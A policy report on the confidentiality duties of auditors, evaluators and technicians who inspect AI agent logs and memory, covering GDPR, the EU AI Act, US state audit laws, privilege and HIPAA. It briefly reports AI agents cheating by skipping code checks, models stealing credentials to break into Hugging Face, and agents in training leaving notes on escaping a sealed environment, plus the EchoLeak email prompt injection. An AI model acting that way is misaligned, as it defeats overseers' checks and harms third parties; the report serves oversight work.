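# Confidentiality duties of auditors and technicians who inspect AI agent memory

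## What agent memory contains and who inspects it

The confidentiality duties of people who inspect AI agents limit what they may read, keep and pass on after opening an agent's records. An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. People open its records to test a model before release, find out why an agent emailed the wrong person, check that a company follows its own safety rules, or fix a fault. The records describe the agent's users, often in intimate detail, as well as people who never used it and the business of the companies that built and run it. Here, "inspector" means anyone outside the agent's ordinary operation who examines those records, whatever their job title.

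*Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), distinguishes chatbots, which respond to a user's message with text and then wait, from agents, which choose their own actions as they work towards a goal. Agents call outside tools, query databases, coordinate with other agents and retain information from one context to the next. An agent that reschedules doctor's appointments or manages a household's money may ask for login credentials, financial records, health information and past correspondence, and the more of these it gets, the more useful it is.

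Four parties have a stake in these records. The developer trains the model. The deployer puts the agent into use, for instance in a booking service, and the user is the person the agent acts for. A bystander is someone the records describe who never used the agent, such as a user's relative, patient or correspondent.

### The records an agent leaves

A log records an agent's run, and the log of a single run is called a transcript. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of the British and American government AI institutes, the evaluation group METR and others, lists what a log can hold: the instructions and messages that go into the model; the model's answers, reasoning and tool calls; whatever the tools send back, such as web responses or terminal output; and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. Transcripts can be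 very long. In the guide's worked example, agents attempted 40 hacking exercises ten times each and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt.

Much of the information about other people in an agent's memory comes from tool results. An agent that searches a mailbox for one invoice may copy twenty messages into its log without the senders' knowledge. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, want developers to retain what each tool returned, what user information was available to it, and its state before and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

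Logs can also contain working credentials. A user may give the agent a password or an API key (a password that one program uses with another) in the middle of a task, and it then stays in the transcript. Unlike a diagnosis or a price, a credential can give whoever reads it access to more information. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, gives a reason to track credentials deliberately. An investigator needs to know whether the agent made each tool call with the user's own identity and permissions or through a separate account with different ones.

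The chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts, and inspectors value it highly. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought plainly showed its plan to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. They also warn that this text does not always match the reasoning that produced the answer. The chain of thought also poses a confidentiality problem, because a model may use it to restate private facts or speculate about the user in words that never reach the final reply.

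Persistent memory is what an agent keeps between sessions. It can be notes the agent writes to itself, a profile of the user, or a searchable store of past conversations from which software retrieves passages relevant to a new request. ChatGPT uses more than one of these. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories, such as a name or a dietary preference, and a separate setting that lets ChatGPT draw on past chats.

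Safety researchers and regulators increasingly apply the principle of auditability to agents, under which authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and after it. To meet this standard, developers need to automatically log inputs, tool calls, parameters and results, and where feasible the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. The log must also be tamper-evident, so that any edits made after an accident can be detected. Because such a log contains so much detail, it is also an attractive target for theft.

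### One entry, four parties

Consider an invented example. A booking company offers families an assistant that handles medical appointments, and the assistant has saved this note:

> 14 March. Dana Reyes books for her father Luis, 79. Luis has missed two neurology visits and Dana now repeats every instruction to him, so he probably has early dementia. Pay Harbour Clinic the partner rate of $95, not the list price of $160. The clinic portal login is dreyes / bluefinch22. Test build M7 wrote this entry. Keep health guesses that score above 0.7.

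Dana is the user, and the note exposes her family worries and her password. Luis is a bystander who never opened the app. The assistant inferred the most sensitive statement about him from missed visits and the tone of Dana's messages. The note also contains the negotiated price of the booking company, which is the deployer, and that price concerns the clinic too. The last line reveals an unreleased model and a detail of how the developer's memory system works. A technician investigating why the assistant booked the wrong day needed almost none of this information.

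Privacy, confidentiality and trade secrecy protect different parties. Privacy protects the person the information describes, so Luis has a privacy interest even though he never signed anything or gave anyone any information. Confidentiality arises when one party entrusts information to another, who takes on an obligation not to disclose it or use it for another purpose. It protects the party who entrusted the information. Trade secrecy protects information that is valuable to a business because its competitors lack it, as long as the business takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The partner rate and the 0.7 threshold could both qualify as trade secrets.

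The difference matters once an inspector signs a non-disclosure agreement. An agreement between the developer and an outside evaluator will cover the test build, and its wording may cover everything else in the file, but Luis is not a party to it, and the developer is the one who can enforce or waive it. A developer can also obstruct oversight by citing its users' privacy to withhold a log that it mainly finds commercially embarrassing.

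### How memory differs from a log

An agent's persistent memory holds facts from many runs, while a transcript covers only one. Together, these facts can reveal things that no single task did. For example, Genasci Smith and colleagues write that an agent can infer cognitive decline, financial distress or immigration status from data it gathered for unrelated tasks.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 80 people who had requested their own data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated it for research. For 96% of the entries, it found no request from the user to remember anything. About 28% of entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% fell into the law's specially protected categories, most often health. Just over half (52%) recorded something psychological; one described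 a named user's fear of failure over major career decisions. A language model did the labelling, and human annotators agreed with it only 74% of the time on the personal-data categories, so those percentages are approximate. The paper judged 84% of the memories to be directly grounded in what the user had said, and an inspector who reads the rest as fact may form a false belief about a real person.

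In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested what users can see of this memory in five commercial agents: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. They invented two people and gave each about 83 personal attributes in 11 categories, from passport numbers to self-harm. They chose unusual values so that a correct answer would point to memory rather than general knowledge. In June and July 2026 they ran about 3,800 conversations through free accounts. Some mentioned the attributes in passing, and others included pasted text with phrases such as "remember this", which a user might copy from an email without meaning them as a command.

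The researchers then questioned the agents under three memory settings: with all memory on, with the chat history deleted but the persistent memory kept, and 48 hours after deleting both. They checked the product's user-facing memory page, if it had one. They also asked the agent what it remembered in general, asked for each attribute by name, and tried indirect requests, such as tasks that needed the attribute.

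When only persistent memory was left, the agents still had an average of 48.9% of the attributes that the invented users had mentioned in passing. Claude had the fewest (31.3%) and ChatGPT the most (80.7%). The pasted "remember" phrases raised the average to 57.6% and raised Copilot's share from 39.8% to 65.1%. In the table, the first two columns of figures cover attributes mentioned in passing, after the chat history was deleted. The last column averages the tests after full deletion.

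| Agent | Attributes on the user's memory page | Gap between the page and what the agent disclosed when asked by name (percentage points) | Answers that still disclosed the attribute after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3 | 17.8% |
| Gemini | none | 30.1 | 3.7% |
| Copilot | none | 34.9 | 10.4% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 0.0 | 2.1% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 9.6 | 15.4% |

The average gap was 21.2 points. No passport, phone or social security number appeared on any memory page in this condition.

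Jarin and colleagues showed that information a user has deleted can still turn up in answers. The lowest of their deletion figures could include lucky guesses at attributes with few possible values, such as gender, but luck is a poor explanation for ChatGPT's answers, which included an invented user's ulcerative colitis and visa approval. Their 48-hour wait does not show that anything is kept permanently. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company removes a deleted chat from the user's view at once and schedules its permanent removal within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations. OpenAI's help pages add that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it, and that the company may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

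The study also tested whether remembered information could leave the product. Of the five products, only Gemini would send an email by itself in these tests. It disclosed 59 of the attributes to an outside recipient at least once, including a home address and emergency surgery after a miscarriage, although none of them appeared in the current conversation. The overall disclosure rate was 31.9%. This rate can't be generalized to the public because the tests used two invented people on free accounts. The products also keep changing, and Meta AI and Perplexity dropped their memory features during the study.

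Users therefore cannot rely on their memory page to give informed consent to an inspection. A technician with access to the company's systems may read things the user has never seen or believes were erased. An inspector who sees only the user's page may miss much of what shapes the agent's behaviour.

### Who inspects, and what they need

Pre-release evaluators test what a model can do, and what it tends to do, before the public gets it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the main kinds of test. Some look for dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Others look for deception or sabotage, measure how much a model would help a malicious person, or try to break its safeguards. Evaluators mostly read transcripts of their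 own tests, which run on made-up tasks, so the secrets in them belong largely to the developer. Tests can still affect outsiders, as when OpenAI models under evaluation stole credentials and broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Deeper evaluations require more than transcripts. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI internally.

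Red-teamers act as attackers, trying to make an agent misbehave, for instance by hiding an instruction in a web page it will read. They need the transcript of each attempt and often details of the defences. Their own notes are sensitive too, because others could use them to repeat a successful attack. Some red-teamers are embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. David Rein of METR (2026) spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the systems the company uses to monitor its own agents, with substantial access to internal systems and staff available to answer questions. Embedded evaluators can come across material that nobody selected for an outsider to read.

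Incident investigators start work after harm or a near miss, and the records they need usually concern real people. Ezell and colleagues use the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. They argue that an investigator needs the email, the intermediate prompts, and the agent's outputs and reasoning to find the cause. In a real attack, these records would include part of somebody's mailbox. They propose putting redacted logs in the incident report and keeping the complete logs for investigators who ask. This works only if the logs still exist. When they wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its usage policies, and it stored nothing under its agreements with some business customers.

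Compliance auditors check whether a company follows the law or its own published policy. They need policies, records of who opened what, and enough sample logs to check that the controls work. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports on AVERI, an auditing institute that Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched in January 2026. In its founding framework, AVERI sets out four levels of assurance and argues that a credible audit depends on deep, secure access to non-public information. MINT Research describes such access as becoming a legal obligation and notes that AVERI supported an Illinois bill, since enacted as SB 315.

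Support and repair technicians get less attention in the safety literature, though they probably open more real users' records than anyone else on this list. They only need to know why a particular agent failed for a particular customer. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI's users can attach a conversation ID to a complaint, which lets the company find the matching logs and metadata. The ID leads to the whole conversation, even if the fault lies in a single tool call.

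Suppliers of log-analysis software are not investigating the agent themselves, and whether they see its logs depends on where the software runs. Inspectors cannot read every log, so they rely on scanners, which are programs that search logs for patterns. Dubois and colleagues built a database of 1,247 transcripts and first searched it for refusals using the keywords "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search caught only a few, because models word refusals in many ways, and the researchers concluded that they needed a more sophisticated method. The usual next step is a scanner that has a second language model read the text. The researchers' software, Inspect Scout, is open source, so an inspector can run it on a private machine. But if the second model runs on another company's servers, that company also receives the logs. The guide lists filtering out personal information among the steps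 to take before scanning.

### Seeing too little, seeing too much

Outside evaluators have mostly complained of seeing too little. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get little time and limited access to the model and information about it, which can make their evaluations less rigorous and their conclusions less certain. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control. Both have an interest in deeper access, as evaluators or advocates of evaluation, but evaluators still cannot find faults in records they cannot open.

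Hurel and colleagues report that developers fear leaked intellectual property, reverse engineering and tampering. They also list accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that continues after the job ends as risks of giving evaluators access. Most of their seven risk categories concern the developer's model and systems. Users and bystanders are also at risk of exposure, and they have less say in the matter. Each additional inspector who holds a copy of a log creates another way for it to leak, and evaluators suffer breaches too.

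Removing sensitive details from an agent's memory can also remove the information an inspector needs to explain its behavior. Suppose the booking assistant stopped offering Luis Reyes morning appointments because it guessed that he had dementia. An inspector who received the note without its health details would see the odd scheduling but not the reason for it. The full note would show the reason, but it would also reveal Luis's supposed diagnosis, his daughter's password and the clinic's price.

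## Which rules bind inspectors of AI agents today

No single law governs the people who read an AI agent's logs and memory. Most of their duties come from the contract that gives them access. In Europe, data protection law adds duties that no contract can remove, and several newer laws on AI and online platforms add others. Legislators wrote most of the newer laws with companies' secrets in mind. In the United States especially, an inspector often faces clearer consequences for leaking a developer's technical details than for leaking a person's medical diagnosis.

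### Contracts

Outside inspectors usually sign a non-disclosure agreement before they see anything. The agreement defines which information is confidential, limits what the inspector may do with that information, and typically states how long the duty lasts and which copies the inspector must return or destroy. If the inspector breaks the agreement, the company can sue for damages or ask a court to forbid further disclosure.

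Developers have a legal reason to insist on an NDA. The law firm Steptoe notes in an article on agents' writings that trade-secret protection depends on reasonable efforts at secrecy. A developer could therefore lose that protection by showing an unreleased model's logs to an outsider with no duty of confidentiality. An inspector who breaches an NDA by disclosing a trade secret can face a federal civil suit, and deliberate theft of trade secrets is a crime.

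Inspectors bound by an NDA still remember what they saw, which matters when the same evaluators work for rival developers. When a lawyer reads a rival's technical secrets during a lawsuit, American judges may bar that lawyer from drafting patents, partly on the premise, quoted by Steptoe, that people struggle to suppress what they have learned. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about auditors who work for several AI companies. One safeguard it borrows from company mergers is the "clean team", whose members may read confidential information but take no part in decisions where that information could create a conflict of interest.

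According to Brundage and colleagues, developers and evaluators generally negotiate these contracts one by one and keep the terms confidential, and some do not disclose who the evaluator was. OpenAI has published some of the confidentiality and publication terms it uses with outside testers. According to a summary by the marketing company Stan Ventures, OpenAI reviews testers' drafts to keep out proprietary or risky information, but not to influence their conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, has described its member companies' practices for secure outside assessments, which they arrange "where appropriate". So unless a law requires an outside inspection, the company decides whether to allow one and on what terms.

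Evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that saw them could train its model to answer them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on the questions and answers without the evaluator's consent.

Users' data usually come under a different contract, the data processing agreement between an AI company and its business customer. Article 28 of the GDPR prescribes much of its content. The agreement must require the AI company to process the data only on the customer's documented instructions, bind everyone who handles the data to confidentiality, pass the same duties on to subcontractors, and delete or return the data when the service ends. It must also include an audit clause that lets the customer, or an auditor the customer appoints, inspect the AI company. The booking company in the earlier example could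 use this clause to send an inspector to the developer that runs its assistant.

Suppliers with thousands of customers prefer not to have each one send an inspector. They commonly offer every customer the same SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant describes and tests the supplier's controls over security and related matters. This exposes far fewer conversations than separate inspections would, but the report is of little use to a customer trying to find out, for example, why an assistant stopped offering a patient morning appointments.

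### The GDPR

The GDPR covers organisations established in the EU, and those elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Under the regulation, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, while a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and must follow the controller's instructions.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, published guidelines on these roles in 2021 with examples that fit inspectors well. An accounting firm that decides for itself which records an audit needs and how long to keep them is a controller, but it could be a processor if its client gave it very detailed instructions. A consultant who fixes a software bug and sees personal data only incidentally is neither, though the client must still guard against misuse. A technician who repairs an agent's calendar connection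 resembles this consultant, but one who has to read the agent's memory to find the fault does not, because reading personal data is part of that job.

An inspector's role can change during the work. An evaluator who keeps transcripts for her own research paper has chosen a new purpose and becomes a controller for it. A developer that holds the booking company's logs only as a processor likewise exceeds the company's instructions if it gives them to an outside evaluator for its own safety research. Even for work that the instructions allow, the developer needs the company's authorisation to bring in another firm as a processor.

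Under the principle of purpose limitation, an organisation that collected data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. To decide whether a new purpose is compatible, the organisation must consider how closely the purposes are related, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for the people concerned and the safeguards in place. Finding out why the assistant booked Luis Reyes on the wrong day is close to the original purpose. A study of how often agents guess at dementia is further away, although the GDPR treats scientific research as compatible if the researchers have proper safeguards. Under data minimisation, the inspector may then use only the data that the purpose requires. For the wrong booking, that might be the dates and the calendar's responses.

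Every use of personal data also needs a lawful basis. Consent is impractical when the memory describes people the company has never met. A legal obligation counts only if it comes from EU law or the law of an EU member state, so an audit required by an American state does not qualify. Most private inspections therefore have to rely on "legitimate interests". The inspector must have a real interest and need the data to pursue it, and the interests of the people described must not outweigh the inspector's.

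Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of health data, even for legitimate interests, unless a further condition applies, such as explicit consent or a specific law on research or substantial public interest. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this rule also covers data that reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly. The assistant's guess about Luis's dementia is therefore probably health data, even if it is wrong. A booking company with a valid ground for handling its customers' health data can probably have a processor check its systems on the same ground. An independent evaluator acting as a controller has fewer options, and this may be the hardest legal obstacle in Europe to outside inspection of agent memory about real users.

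Bystanders have rights under the GDPR even though they never agreed to anything. A controller that obtained someone's data from another source must normally inform that person within a month, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Many inspectors could rely on that exception. Luis could complain to a regulator or sue an inspector who unlawfully caused him harm, even without a contract between them, but he would first have to find out about the inspection.

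Replacing names with codes can reduce the duties of whoever receives the data. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank, replaced their names with codes, and sent the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that coded data are not always personal data for a recipient who cannot realistically identify anyone. The Board still had to tell people beforehand that Deloitte would receive their comments, because the Board itself could identify them. The court applied the parallel law for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR. A developer that replaced the names in its logs with codes might therefore relieve an evaluator of many duties while keeping its own duty to tell users about the evaluator. But agent memory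 is harder to disguise than a short comment, since a note about missed neurology visits and a daughter called Dana may identify a user even without the user's name.

The GDPR has larger penalties than most contracts. Breaches of its basic principles can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of a processor's own duties, the limit is €10 million or 2%.

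### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Article 78 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2025, is a confidentiality rule written for inspections. It binds the European Commission, national authorities, the private bodies that certify some high-risk systems, and anyone else "involved in the application" of the Act. They must protect trade secrets, source code and security interests, and avoid compromising inspections or legal proceedings. This list omits personal data because the GDPR still applies alongside the Act. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, and must secure the data and delete them when they are no longer needed.

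Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and underlie most agents. It can demand documents and other information. If these are insufficient, or if it is investigating a Europe-wide risk, it can also evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary, and may appoint independent experts to do this. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act sets no matching fine for an expert who leaks what the company handed over, so the consequences depend on other EU or national law and on the terms of the appointment.

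It is less clear whether Article 78 covers an evaluator whom a developer hires voluntarily. The evaluator could be "involved in the application" of the Act if the developer uses the results to meet its legal duties, but the article may not cover an evaluator running a purely voluntary test.

The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, is more specific about these evaluators. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories agree to use independent external evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. After release, they agree to give some independent evaluators free access to the model, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards.

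Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators meet certain conditions. One is that evaluators must not intentionally access sensitive or confidential user data in violation of EU law. If they come across such data, they must collect only what is necessary, not spread it, and delete it as soon as the law allows. This provision addresses inspectors reading users' data more directly than anything in Article 78. An evaluator who ignores it faces a modest sanction, the loss of the company's promise not to retaliate.

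### Auditors and researchers under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act covers outside inspection in more detail than the AI Act does. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so they cover an AI agent only if it is part of such a service. These services must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises. The auditors owe confidentiality to the service and to third parties, even after the audit ends. This duty must not adversely affect the audit, which makes it harder for a service to withhold evidence by citing confidentiality.

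The platform may remove confidential information, including that of its users, from the published audit report. It must then send the complete report to the regulators and explain what it removed.

Academic researchers can also apply for access to platforms' internal data to study systemic risks. A national regulator vets them. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they need the data, and describe how they will protect personal data and keep the material secure. They must publish their results free of charge, and the regulator can end their access if they stop meeting the conditions. A platform can ask for changes to a request that would endanger its trade secrets, but the regulator decides. Evaluators of AI agents have no comparable way to get access to a developer's logs.

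### The White House Accord

The broadest promise of outside inspection in the United States is voluntary. It comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI), which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them, and a board committee to oversee the results. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

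On December 3, the White House announced the first deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting by the January date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

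Neither the four commitments nor the deadlines deal with confidentiality. The auditors are supposed to check whether the companies' monitoring and detection are effective. To do that properly, they may need to see what the monitors flagged and missed, some of which could come from real conversations. Each company and its auditor will have to settle in their contract what the auditor may read and keep.

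Practising auditors have criticised other omissions. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter requirements. She objects in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the Accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, also wants rules for auditors. He argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. Desai's proposed standards cover qualifications, methods, conflicts of interest and quality control, but she lists no duties towards the people whose data auditors might read.

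### American state laws

Illinois went further than the Accord in July 2026, when it became the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor must be given access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer may impose confidentiality, forbid the auditor to take notes or make copies, and require the work to take place on its premises. It may do this to protect its trade secrets and business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The Act does not list the privacy of users and bystanders as a reason.

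The developer receives the auditor's report and must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. It also sends the redacted copy to the state. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report, which makes this arrangement weaker than Europe's for platforms. The developer may redact information to comply with other laws, so it can remove a bystander's details if another law protects them.

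Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the Illinois law with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act:

| Law | Outside audit of large developers | Start date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Required every year | January 1, 2028 for audits | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| California SB 53 | Not required | January 1, 2026 | $1 million |
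| New York RAISE Act | Not required | January 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

California and New York only require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Advocates pushed for audit requirements in both states, but neither state enacted them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The penalties in the California, New York and Illinois laws apply to developers. An Illinois auditor who repeated what a user had told an agent might break the developer's confidentiality terms, but the Illinois act sets no penalty for the auditor and gives the user no right to sue.

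Other American laws fill part of this gap. California's consumer privacy law requires businesses to limit by contract what their service providers do with personal information, and HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, binds some contractors directly. The United States has no general federal privacy law that would bind whoever inspects an agent's memory.

### Privilege and lawsuits

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between clients and lawyers about legal advice. An agent that reads a company's email can easily copy such advice into its memory. In American courts, a client who voluntarily shows privileged material to an outsider usually waives the privilege, even if the outsider has promised to keep it secret. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had lost its privilege over lawyers' bills and other records by showing them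 to a Defense Department audit agency.

A separate protection covers "work product", the material that a party or its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. The party usually keeps this protection after showing the material to an outsider who is not an adversary and is unlikely to pass it to one. In 2010 another appeals court found that Dow Chemical had not waived the protection by showing documents to its auditor, Deloitte, which had to keep them confidential. Showing legal material to a government inspector, who might later bring a case against the developer, is therefore probably riskier than showing it to a private auditor.

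Companies sometimes have their lawyers hire the incident investigator in the hope of keeping the findings privileged, but this does not always work. In 2020 a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit. Other documents may not be privileged in the first place. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that documents a fraud defendant had created with Anthropic's Claude were not privileged, although he had later given them to his lawyers.

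Most of an agent's memory is unrelated to legal advice, and opponents in a lawsuit can demand it if it is relevant. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers data "stored in any medium", and Steptoe concludes that opponents can obtain agents' notes on the same terms as other records. These notes can be unusually revealing. While OpenAI was training agents in a sealed environment in 2026, the agents left one another notes about ways to get out. One agent wrote that its plan was "outside intended scope", then argued for continuing because other agents were doing the same. Steptoe expects lawyers to offer such notes as evidence of what a company knew or intended.

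An inspection adds to this exposure because an opponent can also subpoena the inspector's notes and copies, and an NDA does not override a subpoena. The Illinois General Assembly exempted audit papers held by the state from public-records requests, but this does not stop a court from ordering their disclosure.

Lawsuits can expose the conversations of users who are not involved in them. In the copyright case that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a court ordered the company in late 2025 to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The lawyers and experts who read those conversations are inspectors of a kind. A court's protective order restricts how they may use the conversations, and the judge can punish them if they break it.

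### A proposal for enforceable confidentiality

Brundage and colleagues want to strengthen confidentiality duties that now depend mostly on private contracts. Under their proposal, the agreement for each audit would state what auditors may examine, how they may use and store it, and when the company may expand or end their access. Auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. Breaches of confidentiality would carry "contractual, professional, and, where appropriate, legal sanctions". Independent mediators would resolve disputes over access, and auditors would count an unjustified refusal against the company. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out or promote such assessments, including AVERI, METR and Apollo Research.

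Contractual sanctions exist, but the developer decides whether to enforce them. A mediator would help a bystander only if someone raised the bystander's interests in the dispute.

Inspectors can face professional sanctions only if they belong to a profession that can expel its members. In the column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) writes that the Illinois law describes "a profession that does not exist". Latham & Watkins expect few qualified candidates at first, since financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack formal audit experience. Brundage and colleagues propose a body, modelled on the regulator of American public company auditors, that could set standards and revoke an auditor's accreditation. Until such a body exists, the threat of professional sanctions applies mainly to accountants and lawyers,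 who already answer to their own professions.

Legal sanctions vary by place and type of secret. An inspector who misuses personal data can be sanctioned under the GDPR, and one who leaks a developer's methods can be liable under trade-secret law. If an American bystander's details leak from an agent's log, the claims that person can bring depend on state law and the type of record.

The proposal also focuses on the company's secrets. Brundage and colleagues include theft of user data among the risks that auditors should assess, and they acknowledge that privacy law limits access to some datasets, but their case for secure access rests mostly on intellectual property and national security. Contracts could provide some of the missing protection for users without a new law, because the parties can give an outsider the right to enforce them. The EU's standard clauses for sending personal data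 abroad already give this right to the people the data describe. An inspection agreement could give Luis Reyes the same right, as long as someone also had a duty to tell him about the inspection.

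## How health privacy duties follow the data to contractors and auditors

If Harbour Clinic had hired the booking company to manage its appointments, the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) would bind almost everyone who later opened the assistant's note about Luis Reyes, including a technician at a subcontractor the clinic had never heard of. Most health organisations have had to follow HIPAA's privacy rules since 2003. Hospitals, like AI companies, need outsiders to audit their work and repair their systems, so HIPAA's history offers some evidence of how well confidentiality duties work when outsiders handle the data.

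### From the hospital to the last subcontractor

HIPAA applies first to "covered entities", which are health insurers, the clearinghouses that process insurance claims, and most hospitals, clinics and doctors. A covered entity may share patients' information with a "business associate", an outside person or firm that needs the information to do a job for it. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, a law firm's reprint of the rules, lists accounting, consulting, accreditation and quality assurance among these jobs. A firm that a hospital hires to check its AI agent's transcripts would therefore usually be a business associate, and the hospital would not need its patients' consent to hire it.

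The hospital must first sign a contract with the business associate. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, prescribe most of the terms. The business associate may use the information only as the contract or the law allows. With narrow exceptions, the contract may not allow anything the hospital could not do itself. The business associate must also protect the information, report any use the contract does not cover, and open its books to the federal health department (HHS) when HHS checks the hospital's compliance. The hospital must be able to end the contract over a serious violation. HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* gives even a small clinic standard wording to start from, whereas AI developers and their evaluators still negotiate most terms one by one.

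Flow-down extends these duties to subcontractors, much as the GDPR does for processors. A contractor that hires another firm must get that firm's written agreement to the same restrictions, and that firm must do the same with anyone it hires. In commentary reprinted by Bricker Graydon, HHS explains that the hospital doesn't need its own contract with the subcontractor, because each party obtains assurances from the next one down. This saves the hospital paperwork, but the hospital may not know who holds its patients' data three contracts away.

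Business associates were once bound mainly by contract. In 2013 HHS made them directly liable for certain violations and extended the duty to protect patient information to their subcontractors. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), a company can be a business associate even if nobody signed an agreement, and HHS has listed ten provisions it can enforce directly against business associates. A repair firm therefore cannot avoid its duties by not signing an agreement. Outside health care, an American evaluator who reads an agent's logs without signing an NDA may have very little duty of confidentiality to the agent's users.

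An unauthorised use or disclosure is presumed to be a breach unless the hospital or contractor can show a low probability that the information was compromised. The contractor must tell the hospital within 60 days of discovering a breach and, as far as possible, identify the patients affected. The hospital then has up to 60 days to tell the patients. If the contractor is independent, the hospital's 60 days usually start when the contractor notifies it, so a patient may wait up to 120 days. A technician who opens the wrong file in good faith, within the scope of her job, has not caused a breach as long as nobody misuses the information afterwards.

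When the contract ends, the contractor must return or destroy the information and keep no copies, if that is feasible. Otherwise, the contract's protections continue, and the contractor may use what it keeps only for the purposes that made return or destruction infeasible. An auditor who had to keep evidence for her conclusions might qualify for this exception, but she could not reuse that evidence to test another product.

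### How much an inspector may see, and for what purpose

The "minimum necessary" rule requires hospitals and contractors to make reasonable efforts to limit the patient information they use, share or request to what they need for the purpose. A hospital must decide which groups of staff need which kinds of information, set standard written limits for routine disclosures, and review unusual requests individually. Nobody may use or request an entire medical record without a specific justification.

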